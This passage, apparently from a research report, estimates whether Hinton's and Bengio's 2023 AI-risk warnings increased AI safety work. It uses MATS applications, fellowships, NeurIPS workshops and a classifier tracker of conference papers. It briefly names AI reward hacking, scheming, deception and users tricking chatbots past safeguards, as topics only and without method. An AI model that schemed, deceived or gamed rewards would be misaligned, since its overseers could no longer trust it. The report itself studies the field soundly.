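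There is even less evidence for Asia. The 2025 headcount includes one Chinese university group on its technical side, Yang's at Peking University. Its policy side adds the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (2024) and the China AI Safety and Development Association (2025). The list omits too many Chinese groups to show whether hiring there rose or fell.

No one has systematically counted safety appointments over time in any region. The cases above show that universities now use "safety" and "alignment" in senior titles, and who paid for the posts. They don't establish a growth rate, because universities publicise the appointments they are proud of and nobody has searched for equivalent appointments from before 2023. Someone could measure growth by counting the job advertisements that specified safety over ten years, with those for AI ethics and computer security as comparison groups.

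### Company salaries and slow hiring

Faculty counts may also miss an effect of the endorsements because companies compete for the same people. A student whom Hinton persuaded in 2023 might well finish a doctorate and join Anthropic. The University of California, Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) lists a salary of $124,200 to $156,000 for a one-year post as an AI safety research scientist. Oxford's research assistant post pays £35,681 to £39,424. Academic Jobs claims, without giving a source, that technology companies offer AI researchers double the average academic salary.

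The survey data show some of this competition. According to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, departments filled 303 of the 388 assistant professorships they tried to fill in 2025. The most common reason for an empty post was that candidates had turned down the offer (46% of cases), while a shortage of suitable candidates accounted for 21%. The survey does not report where the candidates who declined went, and many probably chose another university.

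Only 7.5% of the professors who left their posts in 2025 went to companies, while 39% retired and 38% moved to other academic posts. These figures cover all of computing, and safety researchers may leave for industry more often, since several AI companies have teams working on their subject. Some professors also work at a company while keeping their post, so a headcount can easily count them twice. When Toronto gave Grosse and Duvenaud their chairs, both were working at Anthropic. Such arrangements have become common enough that the association has published a guide to their pitfalls, announced in its *August CRN 2025* (2025).

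The companies' safety teams are small. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. But experienced safety researchers are so scarce that even small teams can hire a large share of those who could have become professors in a given year.

University hiring is also slow. Departments usually advertise in the autumn for posts that begin the following autumn, and they need approval before they advertise. A dean who read Hinton's warning in May 2023 could have had a new professor in place in late 2024 at the earliest, or a year later if that year's posts were already settled. Training new professors takes even longer. Of the new assistant professors whose previous position the association knows, 38% came from a recent postdoctoral post and only 17% came straight from a doctorate. A student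 who started a doctorate in 2024 because of the endorsements is therefore unlikely to become a professor before about 2030.

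## Doctoral students and trainees

Most people enter AI safety research through a doctorate or a training programme, so if the spring 2023 endorsements drew in newcomers, applications to both should have risen.

The longest run of figures comes from MATS, a research programme in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers for about three months. It started in late 2021, more than a year before the endorsements.

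### Applications to MATS

| Round | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | About 95 | 31 | 33% |
| Winter 2022–23 | – | 58 | – |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 15% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 15% |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | About 100 | About 7% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | About 120 | About 5% |

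MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the application counts from summer 2024 onwards. The first figure is an estimate calculated from the number of places and the acceptance rate.

Applications to MATS grew almost fivefold between the summers of 2022 and 2023, but the endorsements had little time to contribute. The 2023 deadline was 7 May, 39 days after the pause letter reached the press and six days after Hinton announced that he had left Google. ChatGPT had been out for five months by then. MATS also had 15 mentors, up from seven, and had advertised more widely, including on Rob Miles's AI safety channels on YouTube and TikTok. But before the deadline, MATS said that it had yet to see a "massive influx" from the new advertising.

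The next round, open from 20 October to 17 November 2023, was the first to fall wholly after that spring's endorsements. Applications fell by 7%. Part of this drop was probably seasonal, since the winter rounds in the next two years also drew fewer applicants than the summer rounds before them, by 26% and 11%. If a similar drop was normal in 2023, underlying interest rose by between 4% and 25% in six months. Applications may also have fallen because MATS had cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour and a nearby research centre was running two similar programmes that winter. So interest may have grown, but there was no rush of applicants in the six months after the extinction statement.

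The large rise came in summer 2024, when MATS received 2.6 times as many applications as in the previous summer. A student who heard Hinton in 2023 may have needed a year of study before applying, so his endorsement could have contributed to the rise despite the delay. But another year of improvement in chatbots could also have caused it. MATS had also planned to take on mentors in AI governance, which would make the programme attractive to people with a policy background.

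The trend test is of little use here because there is only one earlier summer to compare. If applications had kept rising by 366 a year, as they did from 2022 to 2023, there would have been 827 in summer 2024, which gives an excess growth of 1.4. If they had kept multiplying by 4.9 a year, there would have been over 2,200, which gives an excess growth of only 0.5. The 2023 figure may also include a few people who applied because of the pause letter.

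The apparent jump in 2026 may be largely due to a change in counting. MATS introduced a central review that year, and its 2,210 applicants include those it rejected at the first stage. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of first-stage applicants and about 7% of those who completed every stage. With about 100 places, that implies roughly 2,300 people at the first stage and 1,400 who finished. The published 2025 count of 1,454 is close to the number who finished, so the 2026 pool may have been no larger than the 2025 one if counted the same way.

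Applications to MATS have grown by 70% a year, according to Kidd (2025) in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*. The number of machine-learning papers has grown by 41% a year, so general interest in AI probably does not explain all of the growth in applications. Career prospects may explain some of the rest. According to MATS, 80% of those who finished before 2025 now work on AI safety or security, many of them at leading companies. Mentors also increasingly look for people who can run machine-learning experiments well, whatever their views on human extinction, so the programme suits ambitious engineers who have never thought much about Hinton's warnings.

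Applications to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, were growing 4.7-fold a year by September 2025, according to a figure Kidd relayed. He did not give the number of applicants, and rapid growth is easier from a small base. Entrants can now also get more help with the cost of changing career. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving moved its career-transition grants to BlueDot in September 2026, and BlueDot expects to give $11 million this year after making no grants in 2025. If applications rise again in 2027, this money will be one likely cause.

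### Why places grew more slowly

MATS nearly doubled its places between summer 2022 and winter 2022–23, before any of the endorsements. It then added only two places in summer 2023 and three the following winter, although it was turning away 85% of applicants.

The main limits were money and mentors' time. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that a funding shortage capped the number of scholars that summer. Funding was also short for the winter round, the first after the endorsements. MATS estimates that cutting the stipend let it accept 63 scholars that winter instead of about 45. By that estimate, the programme would have shrunk without the cut. Much of the field was also looking for money at the time to replace what it had lost with FTX.

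Programmes that don't pay their trainees can grow more easily. SPAR, a remote programme that allows part-time work and offers no stipend, accepted about 300 people in one round in 2025, around three times as many as MATS.

The number of mentors has grown faster than the number of places. Seven mentors guided 31 people in summer 2022, whereas about 100 guided 120 in summer 2026. MATS accepted every prospective mentor in 2022 but only 27% for the winter 2025–26 round. Far more researchers now want to supervise, which may be because the subject has become more respectable, because earlier trainees have become experienced enough to teach, or both. Jesse Hoogland, for example, was a trainee in winter 2022–23, according to MATS, and a mentor a year later. The field can grow this way for several years without any new outside cause.

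### Doctoral fellowships

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, also pays for doctorates in AI safety. Its fellowships, named after Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, fund research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how to prevent one. Fellows receive five years of tuition, $10,000 for research expenses and, in the United States, Britain and Canada, a stipend of $40,000 a year.

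The Future of Life Institute funded fewer doctoral fellows after the endorsements. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page lists eight fellows in the class of 2022, three in 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025. If earlier deadlines were in November, as the latest was, the first two classes applied before the pause letter and the last two after it. The institute took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme. Although its campaign had helped make warnings about AI famous, the number of doctorates it funded depended on its own plans and budget.

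The list includes only fellows, not all applicants, so interest may have risen while the number of places fell. One condition of the fellowship may also put applicants off. Fellows must agree to give half their pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they take a job at a company that is racing to build human-level or superhuman AI without pushing for strong regulation. The institute counts Anthropic and OpenAI among these companies.

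Though few, these fellows have helped to train others. Stephen Casper and Erik Jenner, from the class of 2022, and Caspar Oesterheld, from the class of 2023, were among the 16 new MATS mentors in winter 2023–24. Zhijing Jin, from the class of 2022, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. All four probably applied for their fellowships before the endorsements, so the earlier funding contributed more to their later work with students than anything Hinton or Bengio said in 2023.

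Doctoral students were competing for this kind of support well before then. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) reports that 397 people applied for that year's fellowships and four (1%) received them, sharing about $1 million over five years. Some applicants may not have been worried about AI, since a machine-learning student could want a fellowship for the money and prestige. But since the pool was already this large in 2021, a large pool in 2024 would not prove that the warnings had worked.

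If the warnings made safety more respectable in universities, more doctoral students might also spend a few months at MATS. Their number rose from six (10% of scholars) in summer 2023 to 11 (about 18%) the following winter. That increase is too small to mean much, especially as mentors chose them for their skills.

Public funding for doctorates is much larger. In 2022 the British research funder UK Research and Innovation announced £117 million for centres for doctoral training in AI. It expected to support 10 to 15 centres with at least 50 students each, so at least 500 in total. Responsible and trustworthy AI was one of its priority areas, alongside health, agriculture, defence and others. If a tenth of those 500 students work on safety, that is 50 people, more than three times the 15 Buterin fellows. Any increase in British doctoral research from these centres was planned before the endorsements,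 even where students started later. The warnings might still have influenced which topics the students chose.

Applicants to machine-learning doctorates as a whole would be the best comparison group for all these programmes, since ChatGPT presumably attracted people to every part of AI. A rise in the share who name safety as their main interest would be better evidence that the warnings had an effect, particularly if no major new model came out between the two deadlines compared.

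### What entrants say

MATS asked people who filled in its summer 2023 interest form how they had heard about the programme, and 381 replied. MATS concluded that its scholars generally came from AI safety circles and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. MATS mainly advertised by word of mouth and on forums and job boards that these people already used. Most scholars in that round had therefore probably been interested in AI safety for some time before they applied, so a warning published a few weeks earlier is unlikely to have prompted many of them to apply.

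However, people may hear about a programme long after they become interested in its subject. A student who became worried after reading the pause letter in March 2023, then heard about MATS from a friend in April, would have named the friend, and the letter would not appear in the results.

Scholars' alternative plans also suggest that many had already decided to work on alignment. Half of the summer 2023 scholars said that without MATS they might have done research on their own, 46% that they might have studied independently and 41% that they might have worked at a technology company (they could choose more than one answer). The following winter, 24% said they would most likely have done alignment research without a mentor and 13% with one. For these scholars, the programme mattered because it provided a mentor and a salary, and a famous scientist's warning could have influenced their choice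 of subject only at an earlier point.

A survey that asks directly about motives can still miss the influence of senior scientists. If a survey had asked Bengio for his main reason for turning to AI safety, he would probably have named the chatbots, although Stuart Russell's book had already given him the arguments he used to interpret them. A survey can also overstate that influence, because a newcomer may cite Hinton as a respectable reason for a decision that had more to do with friends or a job offer.

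Endorsements can also influence students indirectly. A professor might agree to supervise a thesis on loss of control because Bengio's support had made the subject acceptable, and the student would credit the professor, perhaps without ever knowing that Bengio had played a part. Surveys of accepted applicants also leave out those who were rejected, who by 2025 were the great majority. To find out whether the warnings drew people in, a programme would have to ask all applicants when and why they first took AI risk seriously, and compare those who began in the months between ChatGPT's release and the pause letter with those who began later.

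### Bengio's students at Mila

Doctoral students usually work on something that their supervisor knows well and has money for. Once Bengio had moved his own research towards safety, new students who joined him would have been more likely to work on it, whatever they thought of his public statements. That effect would come from his participation in safety research rather than his endorsement of it. The influence of his endorsement would be easier to see among students of other Mila professors, who had no such practical reason to follow him.

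Hinton is a useful comparison because he had retired from teaching and had no research group to redirect, though he could still persuade students at Toronto. If safety topics had become more common among Bengio's students but not among others at Mila or at Toronto, the most likely cause would be Bengio's supervision. A similar rise in all three groups could be due to the endorsements, but also to better chatbots and access to open-weight models.

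Completed theses cannot yet show whether the endorsements changed what doctoral students work on. A doctorate commonly takes four or five years, so most students who started in autumn 2023 will finish in 2027 or 2028. Most of those finishing now chose their supervisors before Bengio signed the pause letter. Some will have changed topic since they started, and their earlier research proposals would show when. The effect of endorsements is harder to isolate from 2025 onward, because students in Montreal may choose a safety topic partly because LawZero could employ them there.

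## Workshops and papers at the main machine-learning conferences

A change in what researchers study can appear in conference papers years before it appears in theses. Machine-learning researchers publish most of their work at conferences, and the three most prestigious are ICLR in spring, ICML in summer and NeurIPS in December. Each accepts thousands of papers a year after expert review. Each also hosts workshops, usually one-day meetings on a single subject, run by the researchers who proposed them and chose the speakers. A new workshop on safety shows that its organisers and a few reviewers thought the subject deserved one. A rising share of main-conference papers on safety is stronger evidence of interest, because it depends on the decisions of hundreds of authors and reviewers.

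### Workshops before 2023

All three conferences hosted workshops on safety or security before Hinton and Bengio began their warnings. BANDS's *Related Workshops*, a list on the website of a 2023 ICLR workshop, goes back to a 2017 NeurIPS workshop on computer security. Many of the early workshops covered attacks on models and the privacy of their training data. TSRML's *Related Workshops* adds the first workshop on formal verification, held at ICML in 2022, and Ecosyste.ms lists ICML workshops on uncertainty and robustness in 2020 and 2021.

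Workshops also covered long-term safety. ICLR first held workshops on separate topics in 2019, and one of them was Safe ML. Krakovna (2019) writes in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that she and her co-organisers wanted to bring together people working on near-term and long-term safety. Their programme included both fairness and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

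The following year, a NeurIPS workshop covered how AI systems could cooperate with each other and with people. Yoram Bachrach of DeepMind and Gillian Hadfield, then at Toronto, opened it, according to NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI* (2020). In 2021, the speakers at NeurIPS's *Safe and Robust Control of Uncertain Systems* included Rohin Shah and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who both work on alignment.

The most important early case is the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety at NeurIPS 2022. Its organisers believed it was the first at a top machine-learning conference to "emphasize and explicitly discuss" existential risks, according to their announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for good explanations of how the work related to such risks. The prizes suggest that the organisers expected researchers to need encouragement to write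 about existential risks.

The workshop took place on 9 December 2022, nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the conference had accepted it months earlier. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) listed it and suggested 22 September as the deadline for papers. So a leading conference had agreed to a discussion of extinction before the chatbots or the endorsements could have made the subject respectable. The speakers in NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022) were Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh, all university researchers. David Krueger and two others also organised a social event at the conference for people interested in AI safety (NeurIPS, 2022).

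| Year | Conference | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | NeurIPS | Machine Learning and Computer Security |
| 2019 | ICLR | Safe ML |
| 2020 | ICLR | Towards Trustworthy ML |
| 2020, 2021 | NeurIPS | Cooperative AI |
| 2021 | ICLR | Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems |
| 2021 | NeurIPS | Safe and Robust Control of Uncertain Systems |
| 2022 | ICML | Formal Verification of Machine Learning |
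| 2022 | NeurIPS | Machine Learning Safety |
| 2023 | NeurIPS | Multi-Agent Security; Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research |
| 2024 | ICML | Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment; Mechanistic Interpretability |
| 2024 | NeurIPS | Safe Generative AI; Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents; Red Teaming GenAI; Pluralistic Alignment |
| 2025 | NeurIPS | Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models; Mechanistic Interpretability |
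| 2026 | ICLR | Principled Design for Trustworthy AI |
| 2026 | NeurIPS | Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond; Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems |

The table leaves out many workshops on fairness, privacy and robustness, and includes a few that a stricter reader would drop. For example, UC San Diego (2026) lists the 2026 ICLR workshop as covering interpretability, robustness and safety together.

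### Counting the NeurIPS workshops

NeurIPS has been accepting more workshops, so the share of workshops about safety is more informative than the number. A simple way to estimate that share is to search the titles. The narrow count below includes titles with a form of "safe", "align" or "red team" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The wide count adds titles with a form of "trust", "responsible", "robust", "secure", "adversarial", "backdoor", "interpret" or "explain".

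| Year | Proposals | Accepted | Narrow count | Wide count | Wide share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 131 | 60 | 1 | 5 | 8% |
| 2022 | 106 | 63 | 1 | 5 | 8% |
| 2023 | 167 | 58 | 0 | 5 | 9% |
| 2024 | 204 | 56 | 4 | 10 | 18% |
| 2026 | 454 | 102 | 4 | 16 | 16% |

The totals and titles come from the conference's announcements: Goldenberg, Nakashole and colleagues (2021), *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Workshops*; Sedghi and colleagues for 2022; Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues (2023), *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops*; Salim, Han and colleagues (2024), *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*; and NeurIPS (2026). The wide count for 2022 omits a cancelled workshop on adversarial methods and the law.

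Titles are only a rough guide to a workshop's subject. The search misses Cooperative AI and includes a workshop on trust in medical AI. One of the four in the narrow count for 2026 is about child safety, which is a different subject. But the same test applies to every year, so the trend is more informative than any single figure.

The wide share doubled in 2024 and has stayed about level since. If each accepted workshop had still had the 8% chance of counting that it had from 2021 to 2023, about five would be expected to count in 2024, and ten or more would do so by chance in only about one year in 50. The change is therefore probably real, although this calculation assumes random selection and the chairs choose workshops partly for a balance of subjects.

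The timing fits fairly well with the endorsements having had an effect. NeurIPS (2023) closed applications for its workshops on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement and nine weeks after the pause letter reached the press. Few organisers could have assembled speakers and written a proposal in response. NeurIPS (2024) set its deadline at 7 June 2024, which gave organisers a full year.

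ChatGPT had been out for six months by the first of those deadlines, and organisers had clearly noticed it, since Lin and colleagues reported many strong proposals about large language models that year. If chatbots alone were enough to produce safety workshops, the wide count might have risen in 2023, but it stayed at five. This is the best evidence from the workshops that the endorsements had an effect.

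The number of accepted workshops is weaker evidence than it looks, because it can stay flat while proposals rise. NeurIPS accepted 59% of workshop proposals in 2022, but only 35% in 2023 and 27% in 2024. If safety proposals succeeded as often as others, the broad count of safety workshops implies about 8 proposals in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 36 in 2024. Interest may therefore have been rising before the extinction statement, while a shortage of rooms kept the number of accepted workshops flat. The chairs don't publish proposals by subject, so outsiders can't check this.

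The total number of proposals also began rising in 2023. It had fallen from 160 in 2020 (TOPBOTS, 2020) to 106 in 2022, and it reached 454 in 2026. Interest in AI generally was growing, and the subject that gained most was whatever companies had just started to build. The number of workshops with "agent" or "agentic" in their titles rose from two in 2024 to 23 in 2026. Several of the 2026 safety workshops are also about agents, so their organisers seem to be following the technology.

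### Endorsers as organisers and speakers

Bengio's own activity at NeurIPS shifted towards safety. In 2022 he was one of 11 organisers of a workshop on AI for science, according to NeurIPS. ResponsibleFM (2025), a workshop on responsible and trustworthy models in Mexico City, lists him as an invited keynote speaker on the safety and social impact of the most advanced models.

The 18 organisers of that workshop in NeurIPS (2025) include Dawn Song of Berkeley, who had signed the extinction statement, so an endorser also helped run it. But Song had worked on the security of machine learning for years, and the workshop also covered bias, misinformation and privacy. Bengio's name may have helped the organisers get the workshop accepted or attract papers. They would have had a good chance anyway, since NeurIPS had already hosted a workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning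 in 2022.

Other safety workshops did not need the backing of a famous scientist. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) had a regular place on the December programme, and its subject grew out of technical work on the inside of models. NeurIPS (2025) in San Diego also hosted a workshop on reliable machine learning, whose organisers mentioned both older problems, such as missing data, and chatbots that users trick into ignoring their safeguards.

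AAAI, a broader AI conference, also had a safety workshop before 2023. The workshop met online in February 2022 (SafeAI, 2022), and the topics in CPS-VO's *SafeAI 2023* included reward hacking and the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people. AAAI has since added an alignment track to its main conference, which is a larger commitment than a workshop because papers in a track count as full conference papers on a young researcher's record.

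Some organisers hold safety events near a conference without needing its approval. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, runs a series of Alignment Workshops. Its *Past Events* page lists one in Singapore in April 2025, around ICLR, and its *Alignment Workshop* page lists one in San Diego just before NeurIPS 2025 and one in Seoul in July 2026. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Stuart Russell leads, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025.

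Russell's conference is the clearest case here of a new venue that depends on an eminent endorser. But he had been warning about AI since well before 2023, so the spring endorsements did not bring him to the subject. Such events show that organisers had money and willing speakers. They are weaker evidence of respectability among ordinary machine-learning researchers, since no conference committee had to choose them over another subject.

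### The tracker and its classifier

The best data on main-conference papers come from a tracker released in 2026. Its makers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 into four classes by title and abstract. The classes were AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

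| Year | Share on safety | Number on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share of papers is a better measure than the number of safety papers, because the conferences have grown so much. That share still grew 25-fold in seven years. The 2026 share excludes NeurIPS papers, but including them should not change it much, since the three conferences have had similar shares.

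Some of this growth may reflect a change of vocabulary, because the classifier uses only titles and abstracts. A researcher who wrote in 2020 about making text generators less offensive might describe the same work in 2025 as alignment. The NSF grantee who borrowed phrases from the funder's call shows how easily this happens. The endorsements could have encouraged such relabelling by making the word attractive, but it would mean a smaller change in what people study.

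Which papers count as AI safety is also a matter of judgement. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an older, hand-built list, was intended for work that would not exist without concern about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. One of its compilers thought that papers by Dan Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety, were borderline because they would probably exist without that concern. This definition would exclude many of the tracker's 298 papers on adversarial robustness.

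A small error rate would also distort the early years more than the later ones. If the model wrongly marked one accepted paper in a thousand as safety, it would add about 3 papers in 2019, a third of that year's safety total, and about 12 in 2025, less than 2% of the total. The makers published their instructions to the model and its reasoning for every paper, so anyone can check the cases, but their summary gives no error rate against human readers. They did not score how much each paper bears on existential risk because they found that language models judge this poorly.

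### How far above trend?

The growth rate before the endorsements has to come from four years of data. The share rose from 9 in 2,701 (0.333%) in 2019 to 48 in 4,998 (0.960%) in 2022, a factor of 2.88 over three years. The yearly growth is the cube root of that:

g = (0.960 / 0.333)^(1/3) = 1.42

Another three years at this rate would have raised the share to 0.960% × 2.88 = 2.8% in 2025. The actual share was 6.1%, about 2.2 times that, so excess growth is 2.2. The calculation has to use the raw counts because the rounded percentages in the table would give a yearly rate of 1.49 and an excess of only 1.8.

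| Year | Trend share | Actual share | Excess growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 1.9% | 4.2% | 2.1 |
| 2025 | 2.8% | 6.1% | 2.2 |
| 2026 | 3.9% | 8.3% | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the excess comes from a single jump between 2023 and 2024, so on this trend, something raised the level of safety research in that one year. The share then grew by a factor of 1.46 in 2025 and 1.37 in 2026, close to the old rate of 1.42.

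The result depends heavily on the nine papers of 2019. Write s for the share in a given year. The trend value for 2025 is s₂₀₂₂ × (s₂₀₂₂ / s₂₀₁₉), so

excess growth in 2025 = s₂₀₂₅ × s₂₀₁₉ / s₂₀₂₂²

The excess is therefore proportional to the 2019 count, and each of the nine papers adds about 0.24 to it. Luck in reviewing could easily have changed that count by three either way, and the excess would be 1.5 with six papers and 2.9 with twelve. If the classifier made the one-in-a-thousand error described above in every year, correcting for it would lower the excess to 1.9.

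Other ways of drawing the trend mostly give larger values:

| Trend | Share expected in 2025 | Excess growth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth rate, 2019 to 2022 | 2.8% | 2.2 |
| Best-fitting growth rate through all four years | 2.5% | 2.4 |
| Straight line, 2019 to 2022 | 1.6% | 3.8 |
| Constant growth rate, 2020 to 2022 | 1.5% | 4.0 |

Starting in 2020 nearly doubles the excess, because it leaves out the steep rise from 9 papers to 26. It also makes growth in 2025 and 2026 look unusually fast, so the pattern of one jump followed by normal growth depends partly on including 2019. The excess is probably between 2 and 4. The 2024 jump, which is what needs explaining, appears in every version.

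At an excess of 2.2, about 400 of the 744 safety papers in 2025 were above trend. The endorsements, the chatbots and the other causes together account for those 400 papers.

### What the submission deadlines allow

Authors submit papers roughly six or seven months before a conference meets. For the 2023 conferences, the deadlines fell in late September 2022 for ICLR, late January 2023 for ICML and mid-May 2023 for NeurIPS. The ICLR and ICML deadlines came before the pause letter. The NeurIPS deadline came two weeks before the extinction statement and about seven weeks after the pause letter, which left most people too little time to start and finish a project.

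The submission deadlines for the 2024 conferences fell in late September 2023, around the start of February 2024 and in late May 2024, all at least four months after the one-sentence statement. The jump therefore came in the first year when a researcher whom Hinton or Bengio had persuaded could have had a paper ready, which is consistent with the endorsements having contributed to it.

The timing of ChatGPT's release fits almost as well. It appeared after the ICLR 2023 deadline and only two months before the ICML deadline, so it too had little chance to affect papers until NeurIPS 2023. GPT-4 and the LLaMA weights came later still. Llama 2 followed in July 2023, two months before the first deadline of the jump year, so a doctoral student could download Llama 2 that summer and submit a paper on attacks by the autumn.

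Comparing individual conferences would help separate the possible causes. A sharp rise at NeurIPS 2023, which had its deadline in May, would suggest ChatGPT was the cause, since authors had been using it for more than five months by then. If the rise began only with ICLR 2024, the endorsements and Llama 2 would both be more plausible causes. The tracker's makers have published their data for each conference, so someone could run this test in an afternoon.

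Hinton's Nobel Prize in October 2024 allows a rough check on whether his prestige drew authors to safety, since it came before the ICML and NeurIPS 2025 deadlines. If it did, growth might have sped up again, but the share grew 1.46-fold in 2025, barely faster than before the endorsements. Much stronger models also appeared in this period, so the lack of a second jump is about equally strong evidence against prestige and against better models as the explanation for the first.

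The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the scientists' letter that October did not affect these figures, because the last papers in the tracker were due in January 2026.

### Which topics grew?

Over all eight years, the tracker lists fewer papers on losing control of AI than one would expect if people had written safety papers because they had heard warnings about that danger.

| Topic | Papers | Topic | Papers |
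|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Biorisk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
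| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

The five largest topics account for 81% of the papers. Most of this work is easier or more useful now that researchers have capable language models to study. Interpretability researchers need a model's weights, red-teamers need a model with safeguards to break, and the people who build safeguards need the red-teamers' attacks. Companies also use alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and preferences, to turn a raw language model into a product people will pay for.

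Scheming and deception, control, and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, for study) are much closer to what Hinton and Bengio warn about. These topics account for 48 papers, or 2% of the total. With the tests for dangerous capabilities included, the count is 103, or 4%. Researchers who took up safety after the endorsements mostly did not work on the endorsers' main concern.

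There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. Much work on scheming and control appears in blog posts, reports and preprints that the tracker does not cover. Endorsements might also work indirectly, by making all safety research respectable and leaving researchers to choose the topics where experiments are easy. Some of the smaller topics, including scheming and tests for dangerous capabilities, grew from almost nothing over the period. The warnings could have encouraged that growth, but nobody could test a model for scheming until there were models capable of it.

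Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Most of the 2023 papers were submitted before the pause letter or within weeks of it, so the endorsements had little to do with this change.

Papers on fairness and on reliability would make the best comparison group. Researchers in those fields work on the same chatbots and go to the same conferences, but Hinton and Bengio were not mainly talking about fairness or reliability. If those papers also quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, the chatbots would be enough to explain the jump in safety papers. If they stayed level while safety papers rose, the evidence that the endorsements had an effect would be stronger. The tracker's data files contain these categories, but its makers' summary gives yearly totals only for safety.

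NeurIPS held one workshop on algorithmic fairness each year from 2021 to 2024, so fairness workshops did not increase in 2024, when the number of safety workshops doubled. None of the 102 workshop titles for 2026 mentions fairness. The endorsements could explain the difference, because they were about other dangers, but this is a single series of workshops. The technology could also explain it, because jailbreaking and interpreting language models were new problems in 2023, while fairness was an established subject with its own conferences.

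### Who wrote and paid for the papers

The tracker's makers also searched the full text of the safety papers for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found such ties in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers they could retrieve from 2026.

The share of papers with a tie fell from more than half. That starting share is again based on only nine papers, but the later figures confirm the fall. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers from all years have a tie. Excluding 2026, about 450 of 1,350 do, or a third. The search missed an estimated 10% of ties, and including them would raise the 2026 share by only one or two percentage points.

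The organisations did publish more each year, but most of the growth came from people outside them. This agrees with the headcounts, since technical staff at safety organisations roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while safety papers at these conferences rose 15-fold. It also suggests that philanthropic money did not directly cause most of the increase. Authors thank Open Philanthropy more often than any other funder, in 120 papers, or 5% of the total. They thank the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

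Companies appear more often. Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 papers, OpenAI researchers 74 and Anthropic researchers 51. If each paper counts only for the organisation that led it, the training programme MATS comes first, with 48 papers.

Mila, Bengio's institute, comes second on that measure with 46 papers. Even if Bengio had supervised all of them, they would make up only 2% of the safety papers. The true share is lower, because Mila has many other professors and the classifier credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored.

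Endorsements could have contributed to the growth outside the safety organisations, since a laureate's approval might matter most to professors and students with no ties to the field. But a free, downloadable chatbot would also open a new line of work for them. The list of organisations may also miss some support, because a paper funded by an ordinary government grant could look as if it had no tie.

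Career incentives may explain much of what these outsiders do. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a second database, with close to 4,000 papers. Its author, a former trader new to the field, thinks most of them are not substantive and that academics write them to collect citations and get good jobs. This is one person's impression, and the author did not ask any academics. It is plausible, though, that researchers moved to a subject with many open problems and many people to cite them.

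The second database can't be used to check the tracker's growth rate, because its method favours recent work. Its author began with about 350 known papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and kept those that a language model classified as safety papers with high confidence. The author expects to have missed papers from 2020 and 2021 in particular, so the counts for the early years would be too low.

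Data on rejected papers would test respectability more directly. If reviewers used to look down on safety and the endorsements changed their minds, the acceptance rate for safety papers should have risen relative to other papers after spring 2023. Overall acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30% throughout, but the tracker covers only accepted papers, so it can't provide a separate rate for safety. ICLR publishes rejected submissions with their reviews, so someone could run the same classifier on those and compare the acceptance rates for safety papers and other papers each year.

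## Citations of safety papers

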